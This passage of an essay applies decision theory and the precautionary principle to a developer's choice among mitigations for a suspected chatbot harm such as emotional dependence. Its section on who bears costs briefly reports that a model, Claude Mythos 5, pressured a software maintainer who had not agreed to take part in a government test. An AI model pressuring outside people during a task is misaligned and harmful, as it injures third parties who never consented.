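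The FDA took a small step in this direction in draft guidance in January 2026. It has traditionally required drug trials to limit the rate of false positives. According to Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the FDA would no longer require this when a trial formally incorporates substantial earlier evidence, and would let the company propose a standard of success that weighs risks against benefits instead. But in a separate post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), Więcek points out that the passage on weighing the two possible errors is a single paragraph, and doubts that anyone could confidently design a trial from it.

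### Inductive risk

In the calculation above, the consequences of error affect only the threshold, not *p*. This fits Hill's view that the stakes should not change how scientists interpret evidence. Some philosophers think this separation is impossible. Their argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

Rudner argues that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science. They accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever completely verifies one, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that is an ethical judgement. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

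Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that the strength of evidence needed depends on the stakes, but thinks that for this reason scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. For example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for a vet to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to vaccinate a child. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for either the vet or the doctor. The scientist should instead report a probability and let each of them decide.

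A developer with several mitigations is in much the same position as Jeffrey's vet and doctor. If its researchers report a 20% probability of harm, the product team can change the prompt and leave the feature unrestricted. If the researchers have to answer yes or no, the team might skip the prompt change after a "no" or make a needless rollback after a "yes". Yes-or-no verdicts are common in launch reviews, where a test either passes or fails.

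Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which again requires an ethical judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but concedes that this is one of the most serious difficulties for his view. I think Rudner's argument is hard to dismiss on logical grounds, but it matters less in practice, because an estimate of 20% usually leads to the same action as a better estimate of 25%.

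Douglas raises the more practical problem that scientists make judgements with ethical consequences long before they arrive at a probability. Pathologists examined the liver slides from the Dow experiment in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the third examination, in which seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Classifying borderline growths as harmless rather than cancerous makes dioxins look safer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve this problem, because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver. After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

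The same thing can happen when analysts label conversations for signs of emotional dependence. Many conversations will be borderline, and an analyst may recognise the new version from its warmer style. A manager who sees only "20%" won't know how the borderline conversations were labelled. Jeffrey's division of labour can still work if the analysts also report how the estimate changes when they count those conversations one way or the other. If it moves from 14% to 26%, the prompt change is still the best option. If it moves from 14% to 45%, the decision whether to restrict the feature depends on the labelling, and the manager ought to know that.

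### Invented probabilities

One objection to this approach is that nobody knows the probability of harm, so the calculation makes a guess look precise. Jeffrey reports that the most influential statisticians of the 1950s thought that in many cases no number could be justified.

A rough estimate of the probability is enough, because the prompt change is the best option anywhere from about 3% to 30%. People whose guesses differ widely can therefore agree on what to do, unless their guesses fall on different sides of a threshold. A manager who puts the probability at 6% should want the prompt change, while one who puts it at 51% should want the restriction. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi make a similar point about the medical version in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. Doctors can use it with inexact figures if they check whether the conclusion holds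 when the figures change. The costs and harms don't need an absolute scale either, because only their ratios affect the answer.

A developer that refuses to name a probability still implies one by what it does. If it accepts the other figures and leaves the prompt alone, it is acting as though the probability were below about 3%. It could instead use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as minimax, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In the example, the worst cases are losses of 100 for doing nothing, 71 for the prompt change, 50 for the restriction and 40 for the rollback, so a developer using minimax would choose the rollback however faint its suspicion. Jeffrey calls the rule extremely pessimistic, though he allows that it may suit some situations and regrets that nobody has said which.

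The objection applies more strongly to *e*, since developers mostly have to guess how much a mitigation helps. If the prompt change removed 3% of the harm instead of 30%, its threshold would be 33%, and making the change at a 20% probability of harm would be worse than doing nothing. A mitigation with small downsides has a low threshold only if it works, and a developer can easily persuade itself that adding a sentence to a prompt has dealt with a problem.

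### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Because *H* is in the denominator, the threshold approaches zero as the harm grows. If the harm were 10 billion units instead of 100 and the costs stayed the same, a probability of one in 100 million would justify the rollback. Anyone who could imagine a terrible enough outcome could then demand the withdrawal of any model. Jeffrey notes that Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes faith worthwhile, has this form.

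One reply is that a mitigation could also cause a remote catastrophe. Withdrawing a model has a tiny chance of disabling a hospital system at the worst moment or delaying an important medical discovery. Without evidence for either disaster, nobody can say which is more probable, so the calculation gives no reason to act either way. A signal changes this by raising the probability of one of them. It is therefore reasonable to ask for some evidence of the particular harm before doing the calculation.

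Another reply is that people can't estimate such small probabilities. A team may be able to tell 5% from 30%, but it can't tell one in a million from one in a billion, and at that scale the decision depends entirely on which of the two is right.

Neither reply justifies ignoring small probabilities in general. Rudner asks how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off. Being 95% sure would plainly not have been enough. A developer with real evidence of a 1% chance that its model helps people make weapons capable of killing thousands should act on it, even if doing so has large downsides. The formula doesn't show when evidence is too weak to use. This limitation rarely matters for harms like emotional dependence, because the probabilities in dispute are usually at least a percent or so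 and the losses, though large, are limited.

### When cheap mitigations accumulate

A low threshold for mitigations with small downsides leads to many false alarms. Suppose a developer has 40 separate suspicions, each with a 5% probability of being correct. For each one, a prompt change would remove 30 units of harm if the suspicion is correct, and would have a downside equivalent to 1 unit either way. Every change is worth making, since it removes an expected 1.5 units of harm. But about 38 of the 40 will address harms that don't exist, and users will get a model that gives too many warnings and reservations.

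This is still the right policy if the costs simply add up, since the changes cost 40 in total and save an expected 60. But the costs probably don't simply add up. One cautious instruction may make a model slightly more guarded, but forty may make it exasperating and may start to conflict with each other. If each change costs 0.05 more than the one before, the eleventh only breaks even, and the developer should stop there unless a later suspicion is stronger. *C* therefore has to be the cost of adding a mitigation to the product with all the earlier mitigations in place.

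The developer can set a date for removing each mitigation that has only small side effects, unless someone shows that the probability of harm is still above the threshold. It can also occasionally A/B test the product with and without all of these mitigations, because a single one often degrades the product too little for a test to detect. Without these steps, the objection is fair, because a series of sensible decisions can produce a bad chatbot.

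### Who bears the costs

So far, *C* and *H* have been totals for everyone affected. But the developer makes the decision, and it bears much of the cost of a mitigation and only part of the harm. Suppose it counts the full cost of each mitigation but only a fifth of the harm, the part that comes back to it through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Every threshold is then five times as high. The prompt change needs a probability of about 17% instead of 3%, and the restriction would need 150%, so the developer would never choose it, even if it were certain that the feature was hurting people. A company can reach this position while assessing the evidence honestly if it leaves other people's losses out of the calculation.

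In medicine, the patient bears most of the harm from the disease and most of the side effects of treatment, and can help decide how to weigh them. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this weighting to the formula. A patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as equivalent harms of the disease has a threshold twice as high. Chatbot users differ at least as much in how they weigh harms, but a system prompt applies to all of them. A developer can let users choose some settings, which works fairly well for tone but less well for emotional dependence, because the users who would object most to a restriction may be the ones who are already dependent.

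Adding up everyone's losses also hides who bears them. A restriction might mildly inconvenience millions of people to protect a few thousand from serious injury, or it might deprive isolated people of a feature that gave them real comfort. Even if the totals were equal, people could reasonably judge the two cases differently. Third parties have the strongest claim to be counted, since they get nothing from the model and can't avoid harm by quitting it. For example, the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured during the British government's test had never agreed to take part.

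Douglas describes the same conflict over dioxins, where too much regulation costs industry money and too little harms public health. She considers it implausible to give either side no weight at all. A developer could show how it weighs losses by writing down, before it looks at the evidence, which ones it is counting and for whom. Outsiders could then object to the weighting directly instead of inferring it from what the company did.

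## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

A developer that puts the probability of harm at 20% has reason to change the prompt, but it could also run a study first and decide with a better estimate. Decision theorists measure the benefit of such a study by its value of information, which is how much the results are expected to improve the decision. The developer can compare that benefit with the harm users may suffer while the study runs.

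### What a study is worth

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) starts from an imaginary experiment that reveals the truth. In the chatbot example, if the developer learned that the harm was not real, it would do nothing and lose nothing. If it learned that the harm was real, it would choose the rollback and lose 40 units. The harm has a 20% chance of being real, so the developer's expected loss before it learns the answer is 8 units. Without a study, its best option is the prompt change, which has an expected loss of 15 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 7 units.

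No real study is perfect, so 7 units is a ceiling on what any study could be worth. If a study would cost more than that, the developer can reject it without asking how accurate it would be. Ronald Howard illustrates perfect information as an answer bought from a clairvoyant in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

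Now suppose the developer can run a real study with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Result | Chance of this result | Updated probability of harm | Best option | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 24% | about 67% | Feature restriction | 36.7 |
| Negative | 76% | about 5% | Prompt change | 4.7 |

The average of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities, is about 12.4, so the study is worth about 2.6 units. All of that value comes from a positive result, because after a negative one the developer would make the same prompt change it would have made without the study.

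A study has value for a decision only if some possible result would change the choice. For example, a developer whose estimate is 8% might consider a weaker study, with 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity. A positive result would raise the estimate to about 26%, and a negative one would lower it to about 4%. The prompt change is the best option at both estimates, so the study has no value for this decision. At a starting estimate of 20%, the same study would be worth about 1.4, because a positive result would then justify the restriction.

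The developer could also study how well the prompt change works. Suppose it is equally likely to remove 60% of the harm or none of it, which averages out to the 30% assumed so far. Finding out which would be worth 1.5 units, because the developer could switch to the restriction if the prompt change removed none. Replaying saved conversations could at least show within days whether the new prompt changes the model's behaviour.

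The value of learning two things together can be lower or higher than the sum of their separate values. A developer that knew for certain whether the harm was real would choose between the rollback and doing nothing, so learning how well the prompt change works would have no further value. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid, and learning both is worth slightly more than the sum of what each is worth alone.

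### The cost of delay

*Sequential Decisions* sets out a basic theorem that it is always better to postpone a final decision if a free experiment might change it. An experiment is free only if the delay has no downside, and people keep using a deployed model while it is being studied, so any harm it causes continues.

Suppose that harms and costs accrue evenly over some period, such as the months until a new version replaces this one, and that the study costs nothing. If the prompt change is in place during the study, the developer loses nothing by waiting for the result before considering anything more drastic. Its expected losses are the same as without a study until the study ends, and lower afterwards. A study that ends halfway through the period is worth half of 2.6, or 1.3. Waiting is therefore nearly always right in this case, unless the study costs more than it is worth.

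If the developer does nothing during the study, its losses run at a rate of 20 per period, instead of 15, until the result arrives, and then fall to 12.4. Studying first is then better than changing the prompt immediately only if the study ends within about the first 35% of the period, which is about a month for a version that lasts three months. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial would barely fit in that time, even without counting recruitment and analysis.

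The developer therefore often doesn't have to choose between acting and studying. It can study the harm while using whichever mitigation is best at its current estimate. At 20% that is the prompt change, and at 50% it would be the restriction.

US health authorities did something like this in 2005, after a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents was introduced. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) reports that by that summer, four cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary form of paralysis, had been reported after vaccination. The authorities issued national alerts and revised the information sheet for parents. Vaccination continued, and so did weekly monitoring in eight health plans. After about 120,000 doses, the monitoring had found no cases among vaccinated adolescents. This was weak reassurance,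 because at the background rate the researchers used, only about 0.2 cases would have been expected in that many people without the vaccine. A firmer answer was going to take years, but parents had the warning in the meantime.

### Irreversible steps

Some choices make later information useless. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner deciding whether to preserve or develop land. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it later, but one who builds can't restore the wilderness after learning how valuable it was. Preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because the owner can still respond to new information. The OECD also credits the idea to Henry, who published in the same year.

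The same reasoning can raise the threshold for a mitigation that a developer can't undo. Suppose the developer's estimate is 35%, just above the restriction's 30% threshold, and results from a free study with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity will arrive halfway through the period. If the developer can lift the restriction later, it should restrict the feature now, because the expected loss is 21.5, against 22.3 if it starts with the prompt change. If it can't lift the restriction, restricting now has an expected loss of 23.4, because a negative result would come too late to help. It is then better to start with the prompt change, even though the restriction looks better on today's evidence alone.

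Irreversibility can also favour acting early, because harm may be as hard to undo as a mitigation. But permanent harm alone is not a reason to hurry. A death is permanent, and the developer should give it full weight in *H*, but a restriction next month would still prevent next month's deaths. Waiting does additional harm when it makes the later mitigation less effective, for instance if users who have become dependent stay dependent after the model changes. Publishing a model's weights is a clearer case, since the developer can't recall them. Even a modest suspicion is a good reason to postpone publication if a useful study is under way.

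It can be hard to tell in advance which steps are reversible. US regulators easily lifted their 2021 pause on a Covid-19 vaccine, but they couldn't reverse any resulting public distrust as easily.

This argument is also difficult to apply to AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, but much of the information about chatbots comes from people using them. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that when people can discover harms only through real use, slower adoption also means slower learning. This generally favours faster adoption, particularly if adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are more cautious. In their model, society also learns about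 the risks over time, but the best path is slow adoption at first and faster adoption later.

Both papers are about how fast an economy should adopt AI, so neither settles what to do about one suspect model. A developer can usually learn what it needs from far fewer people than a full deployment exposes to the model. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users is more than 2,000 times the number of people in Kirk and colleagues' two trials. Gans's argument therefore supports keeping a suspect version in use somewhere, but only weakly supports leaving everyone on it.

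### Watching the data as they arrive

A developer that is monitoring users doesn't have to fix the length of a study in advance. It can check the data every day and stop when the evidence is clear enough. But each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. A 5% significance test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst runs it once, and about 19% of the time if the analyst runs it ten times at evenly spaced points as the data accumulate.

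*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem at Netflix. The company tries new software on a small random group of users, a method called canary testing, and compares them with users of the old version. Its engineers wanted to catch faults early, so they kept repeating statistical tests that are valid only when run once.

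Sequential tests are designed for checking the data repeatedly as they come in. In the version Abraham Wald developed in 1945, the analyst keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops when it is high enough to conclude that there is harm, or low enough to conclude that there isn't. If the product is harmless, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20, however often the analyst checks.

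Wald's test requires the analyst to say in advance how large the suspected increase in risk is, such as a doubling. As Lieu and colleagues explain, a poor guess can delay the alarm or prevent it. Vaccine researchers therefore developed a maximised version, which uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best. If *c* cases have occurred and *μ* would be expected from the base rate, the logarithm of the maximised ratio is

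(*μ* − *c*) + *c* ln(*c*/*μ*), when *c* is greater than *μ*.

Choosing the best fit after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, so the limit has to be higher. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give exact limits that keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. If monitoring will end once five cases would be expected without any added risk, the limit is a log-likelihood ratio of about 3.3, or a likelihood ratio of 27. If it will continue until 100 would be expected, the limit rises to about 3.95, or a likelihood ratio of 52, because longer monitoring allows more chances for a false alarm.

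Suppose a chatbot developer expected two reports of a severe incident by now and has received six. A harmless model would produce six or more less than 2% of the time, so the result would be significant in a single test. But the formula gives 2.6, below the limit of 3.3. A seventh report would raise it to 3.8 and trigger an alarm.

Requiring a minimum number of cases before an alarm can sound can speed up detection. Kulldorff and Silva calculated the effect of setting that minimum at six. This rules out some early false alarms, so the threshold for later alarms can be lower. In one of their set-ups, where the product doubles the risk, the average wait for an alarm falls by about 6% and the chance of detecting the problem rises from 92% to 95%. But if the product multiplies the risk by ten, the alarm takes about twice as long. They also explain that speed matters more here than in a clinical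 trial because, once a product is in general use, an alarm a few weeks earlier protects many people who aren't part of the monitoring.

Raiffa and Schlaifer disagree with part of the reasoning behind adjusted limits. They argue that once the data are in, the reason an experimenter stopped usually doesn't affect what the data mean, so six reports are the same evidence whether someone checked once or 50 times. Their argument is convincing for a developer that combines the evidence with a reasonable starting probability and compares the result with an action threshold. It doesn't justify unadjusted limits for an automatic alarm that goes off whenever a test is significant at the 5% level, which is how many monitoring systems work.

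Adjusted limits protect only against false alarms caused by chance. If the expected number of cases is set too low, or publicity inflates the number of reports, the test can produce a strong but false signal. Lieu and colleagues looked for outcomes with clear clinical definitions and avoided ones like dizziness, because earlier pilot work suggested that vague outcomes would also produce false signals. Emotional dependence is more like dizziness than a clearly defined outcome such as paralysis, so a developer would need to decide how to measure it before monitoring starts.

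Monitoring only the average can also miss harm to some users. A new version of Netflix's software may make the longest waits for a video longer without changing the average wait, and those longest waits affect users whose connections are already poor. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of waiting times. Chatbot developers should probably compare whole distributions too, because emotional use of ChatGPT was spread so unevenly across users.

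### Mitigations that produce evidence

A developer can run a rollback as a canary test in reverse by returning a randomly chosen tenth of users to the earlier version. The developer compares them with the other users for a few days or weeks, then extends or cancels the rollback. Random assignment avoids the flaw in the invented study of emotional dependence, where the heaviest users were concentrated in one group.

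Sometimes collecting this evidence has almost no downside. If a rollback has to be gradual anyway, like OpenAI's day-long replacement of the GPT-4o update, switching users back in random order doesn't increase the average wait. A day is too short to measure loneliness or dependence, but it could show whether users on the earlier version received less flattery or were less likely to act on an impulsive plan they had mentioned.

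Some ways of acting destroy evidence or prevent its collection. An immediate rollback for everyone leaves no comparison group. If users choose whether to turn on a protective setting, those who do will differ from those who don't, which confounds any comparison between them. A developer that deletes the suspect version can no longer replay conversations with it. Preserving evidence is not a good reason to leave people in serious danger, but some of these losses are easy to avoid. Even in an emergency, the developer can keep a copy of the withdrawn model and record exactly when each group of users lost access to it.

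### Leaving a comparison group exposed

Members of a comparison group don't get the mitigation, which makes the group useful but also troubling. Raiffa and Schlaifer count this against the experiment. In their example of a clinic director testing a new drug, they measure both the effect on patients in the test and the benefit to later patients by the number cured.

By that method, a small comparison group is easy to justify. At a 20% probability of harm, the prompt change is 5 units better than doing nothing over the whole period. Withholding it from a tenth of users for a third of the period would lose about 0.17 units, but the study's result would be worth about 1.8 units over the remaining time.

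But the people in the comparison group bear the whole of that 0.17, and they didn't consent to it. In a 1980 paper, Howard starts from the principle that no one may impose a large risk on another person without that person's consent. A benefit to everyone else doesn't remove the objection. The principle allows small risks, and Howard thinks society has to work out which risks are small enough. A slightly more flattering chatbot probably qualifies for most users, but it may not for someone who is already losing touch with reality.

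A developer can avoid much of the conflict by giving everyone the prompt change and randomising only the restriction. When the probability of harm is 30%, those two options have the same expected loss, so neither group is expected to be worse off. The study with 80% sensitivity is also worth about 5 units at that point, nearly twice as much as at 20%, because the decision is so close. The developer should still give stronger protection to users who show signs of a crisis, even though the experiment will then provide less information about them. It should also decide beforehand what result would end the comparison early. Asking for consent would be better still, although people who agree to take part may not be typical users.

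### When more research means delay

Critics of industry often see calls for more research as a way to delay action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to many precedents, including the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which appeals to evidence-based policy served to play down the urgency and protect industry. Those cases don't show that any particular request for research is insincere, and sometimes the evidence is too weak to justify a drastic step.

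It is fairer to judge a proposal to wait for a study by the value of the information it would provide than by guessing at motives. Someone who wants to wait should be able to name a result that would change their mind, say when it will arrive, and explain what will protect users until then. A company that can't name such a result isn't waiting for evidence. People who demand immediate withdrawal should also say what would persuade them that the model is safe, since they may be just as unwilling to do so.

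A developer can also cause delay without bad faith, by undervaluing research. Suppose, as before, that it counts only a fifth of the harm. The study that is worth 2.6 units to everyone together is worth only about 0.5 to the developer. If the study costs 1 unit, the developer will decline to run it and can then truthfully say that there is no good evidence of harm. Outsiders can rarely run the study themselves, because the developer has the data and controls which users get which version. This is a strong argument for Casper and colleagues' proposal that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks.

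## What does the precautionary principle add?

An action threshold is useful only to someone who can at least roughly estimate the probability of harm. Governments often can't, and since the 1970s they have developed a family of rules for such cases, known as the precautionary principle, which permit or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces the principle to German environmental policy and notes that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ widely in how much evidence they require.

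### Five versions and their evidence conditions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, and it rules out "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". A government can still decline to act for other reasons, such as that the damage would be minor or the measure too expensive. A developer that uses action thresholds already complies, because it never waits for certainty.

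The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a stronger version, written by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, and calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Taken literally, that burden is very hard to meet. A developer could be 95% confident that its model injures fewer than about one in a million users if 3 million people used it without injury, but the developer couldn't get that many users without releasing the model.

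The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between the two. An authority may invoke the principle when the data are too poor to determine the risk but a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that a danger exceeds the EU's chosen level of protection. Lack of proof of cause and effect doesn't justify inaction, and authorities should consider the views of a credible minority of scientists. Any measure must be proportionate, meaning no more burdensome than the plausible harm and the evidence warrant, and the authority must review it as the science develops. Funding research and deciding to do nothing both count as responses.

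Trade law starts from the opposite presumption. Under Article 2.2 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety measures, countries may not maintain such measures without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. A country may then act provisionally on "available pertinent information", but it must seek better information and review the measure within a reasonable time. In 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to let Japan use this exception to defend restrictions on American apples, because there was enough evidence to assess the risk, which was negligible. By the same reasoning, a developer whose large, well-run trial found no harm could not keep citing uncertainty to justify restricting its model.

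The Pfizer Animal Health case of 2002 addressed the minimum evidence needed for precautionary action. In December 1998 the EU's Council banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, although nobody had proved the link. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the EU's scientific committee thought the Danish data did not justify a ban on one of the drugs, virginiamycin. Pfizer, its only producer, sued and lost. The court held that authorities may act before the evidence is conclusive or the harm appears, but not on a purely hypothetical risk "founded on mere conjecture". The best available science must support some probability of harm. An authority that departs from its scientific committee's opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific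 quality as the committee's.

The testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off would probably have failed this test. But the test is meant for governments restricting other people's products, and OpenAI was deciding about its own. Requiring this much evidence makes sense before a company is forced to act, but much less sense before it acts voluntarily.

The philosopher Neil Manson argues that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a level of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy that follows when both levels are reached. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses much the same analysis, which makes the versions easy to compare.

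| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causal links are unproven | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects beyond the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate, reviewable measures, or none |
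| WTO Article 5.7 | Risks to human, animal or plant life or health | Too little to assess the risk properly, but some pertinent information | Provisional measures, further research and review |
| Pfizer, 2002 | Risk above the level the authority accepts | More than conjecture, with scientific support | Anything up to a ban |

A version of the precautionary principle that requires a drastic remedy even when the harm is small and the evidence is weak would forbid a great deal. The Wingspread statement comes closest to this, and the most serious objections are to versions like it.

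### The objection that precautions carry risks too

Sunstein argues that the strong principle gives no guidance at all. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown the step to be safe.
2. In the cases people argue about, every option might cause serious harm, including doing nothing.
3. Nobody can show that any of the options is safe.
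4. The principle therefore forbids all of them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the principle has to reject one of them. The second is hard to reject if "might" means only that the harm is possible. In the invented case of the chatbot update, leaving the update in place might make users emotionally dependent, a rollback might take away something an isolated person needs to cope, and a restriction might drive people to a worse chatbot. Defenders do better to reject the first premise, because neither the Rio Declaration nor the Commission calls for anything like it.

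Sunstein accepts that regulators needn't wait for proof and that even a low risk may justify action, as it does for spending against terrorism. He objects that people find the strong principle workable only because they look at some of the risks and ignore others. He attributes this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, which makes people focus on what a new technology might take away and overlook what it might offer. With a model already in use, though, loss aversion may have the opposite effect, because withdrawing the model feels like the loss, as the anger over GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 suggests.

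Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, proves in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that a version of the principle that sounds modest conflicts with three conditions most people would want any decision rule to meet. This version says that if one option is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, we should choose the other. The first condition is that the rule must rank all the options without going round in circles. The second is that if an option is at least as good as its rival whatever happens, the rule must rank it at least as high overall. The third is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly balance a worsening of the ordinary outcomes.

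Most of the conflict comes from the assumption that other benefits can offset a higher risk of death. If they can, two options can be equally good even though one is more likely to kill somebody. Under the precautionary rule, the safer of the two is strictly better, which contradicts their being equally good.

Suppose that removing a chatbot's medical answers would cut the chance of a death from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million but leave millions of people less well informed. Peterson's rule would require the removal however much those people lost. Some defenders accept this result and refuse to trade safety against other benefits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Aldred's proposal that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. But every useful chatbot probably raises somebody's risk of death a little, so a developer that applied this idea to all fatal outcomes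 could never release one. Peterson's proof is a good reason not to give safety absolute priority, but it doesn't apply to the Rio principle, which calls only for cost-effective measures.

### Repairing the principle

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers both objections with an account of proportionality that has two parts, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the conditions that justify it don't also rule it out. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. If the conditions are so loose that they rule out every option, including inaction, Steel would tighten them until at least one option remains.

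Suppose a developer decides to take precautions against serious psychological harm whenever a randomised trial points to such harm. A trial then finds more emotional dependence among users of the new version, so the rule excludes leaving the update unchanged. It allows the developer to change the prompt, which could conceivably hurt someone too, because no trial suggests that it does. The rule would also exclude withdrawing the whole product if an earlier trial had found that isolated users deteriorated when they lost access. If the developer had treated the mere possibility of harm as enough evidence, the rule would have excluded every option, as Sunstein predicts.

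This reply works, but it has two weaknesses. Anyone allowed to adjust the conditions can keep adjusting them until they get the answer they want. Consistency is also a yes-or-no test, so a precaution passes even if it does widespread damage that falls just short of "serious". The expected-loss calculation would count that damage.

Stephen Gardiner instead keeps a drastic rule but restricts where it applies. The rule is maximin, also called minimax, which compares options only by their worst cases. It is implausible as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on which of two scenarios occurs, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option because its worst case is better by 1. But if the first scenario has a 99% chance of occurring, the first option yields 6.99 on average and the second yields 14.9.

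Gardiner would therefore use maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls: nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimate would be extremely insecure; the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees; the other options could have unacceptable outcomes; and those outcomes are realistic.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot meets the last condition and perhaps the third. It doesn't meet the first, because a developer can look at past updates and say with some confidence that the probability is closer to 10% than to 0.01%. It doesn't meet the second either, because people care a lot about what a better chatbot can do. A suspicion that a model could help someone start an epidemic comes closer to meeting all the conditions, if nobody can say whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. Even then, the developer would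 have to care little about the benefits it gave up, which is doubtful for a model that also speeds up medical research.

Like maximin, minimax regret works without probabilities. It compares each option with the best one for the circumstances and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the chatbot example, where the harm was 100 units, the two rules lead to different choices.

| Option | Loss if the harm is real | Loss if it is not | Largest regret |
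| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Prompt change | 71 | 1 | 31 |
| Feature restriction | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Rollback | 40 | 35 | 35 |

Maximin chooses the rollback, as before, while minimax regret chooses the restriction. Philosophers disagree about which rule is properly precautionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Chisholm and Clarke for minimax regret and Hansson for maximin. Judged by expected loss, the rollback is best only if the probability of harm is at least 71%, and the restriction is best only if it is between 30% and 71%. A developer that chooses either rule because it has no estimate of that probability is therefore acting as though the probability were quite high.

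### A low bar fixed in advance

Jonathan Birch's work on animal sentience (the capacity to have feelings such as pain) addresses Steel's problem of adjustable conditions by setting the standard of evidence before the argument starts. His 2017 paper, *Animal Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*, proposes a deliberately low standard. Under this standard, the law should protect a whole order of animals (a biological group, such as crabs and their relatives) if normal scientific experiments give statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. Protection does not depend on settling whether the animals are sentient or how probable it is.

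A bar this low will lead to some mistakes. If researchers tested an animal for ten indicators that it lacked, using independent tests at the 5% level, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one anyway. Birch accepts more of these errors to avoid leaving suffering animals unprotected. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he limits the harm from these errors by requiring a proportionate response. A precaution must be ethically permissible, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats comparable risks. British law combines a low bar for evidence with a modest consequence. After Birch led a review of the science, a 2022 act recognised octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient. The act has a committee report on whether ministers have paid due regard to animals' welfare and requires ministers to respond, but it doesn't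 ban eating or catching these animals.

Birch's scheme would transfer quite easily to suspected harm from a chatbot. A developer could decide now to change the prompt within a day if replays of saved conversations show a new version encouraging dependence more often than the old one. It could also decide that this result will never be enough to justify withdrawing the new version. Staff would then have no reason to argue about whether the result was strong enough when it arrived.

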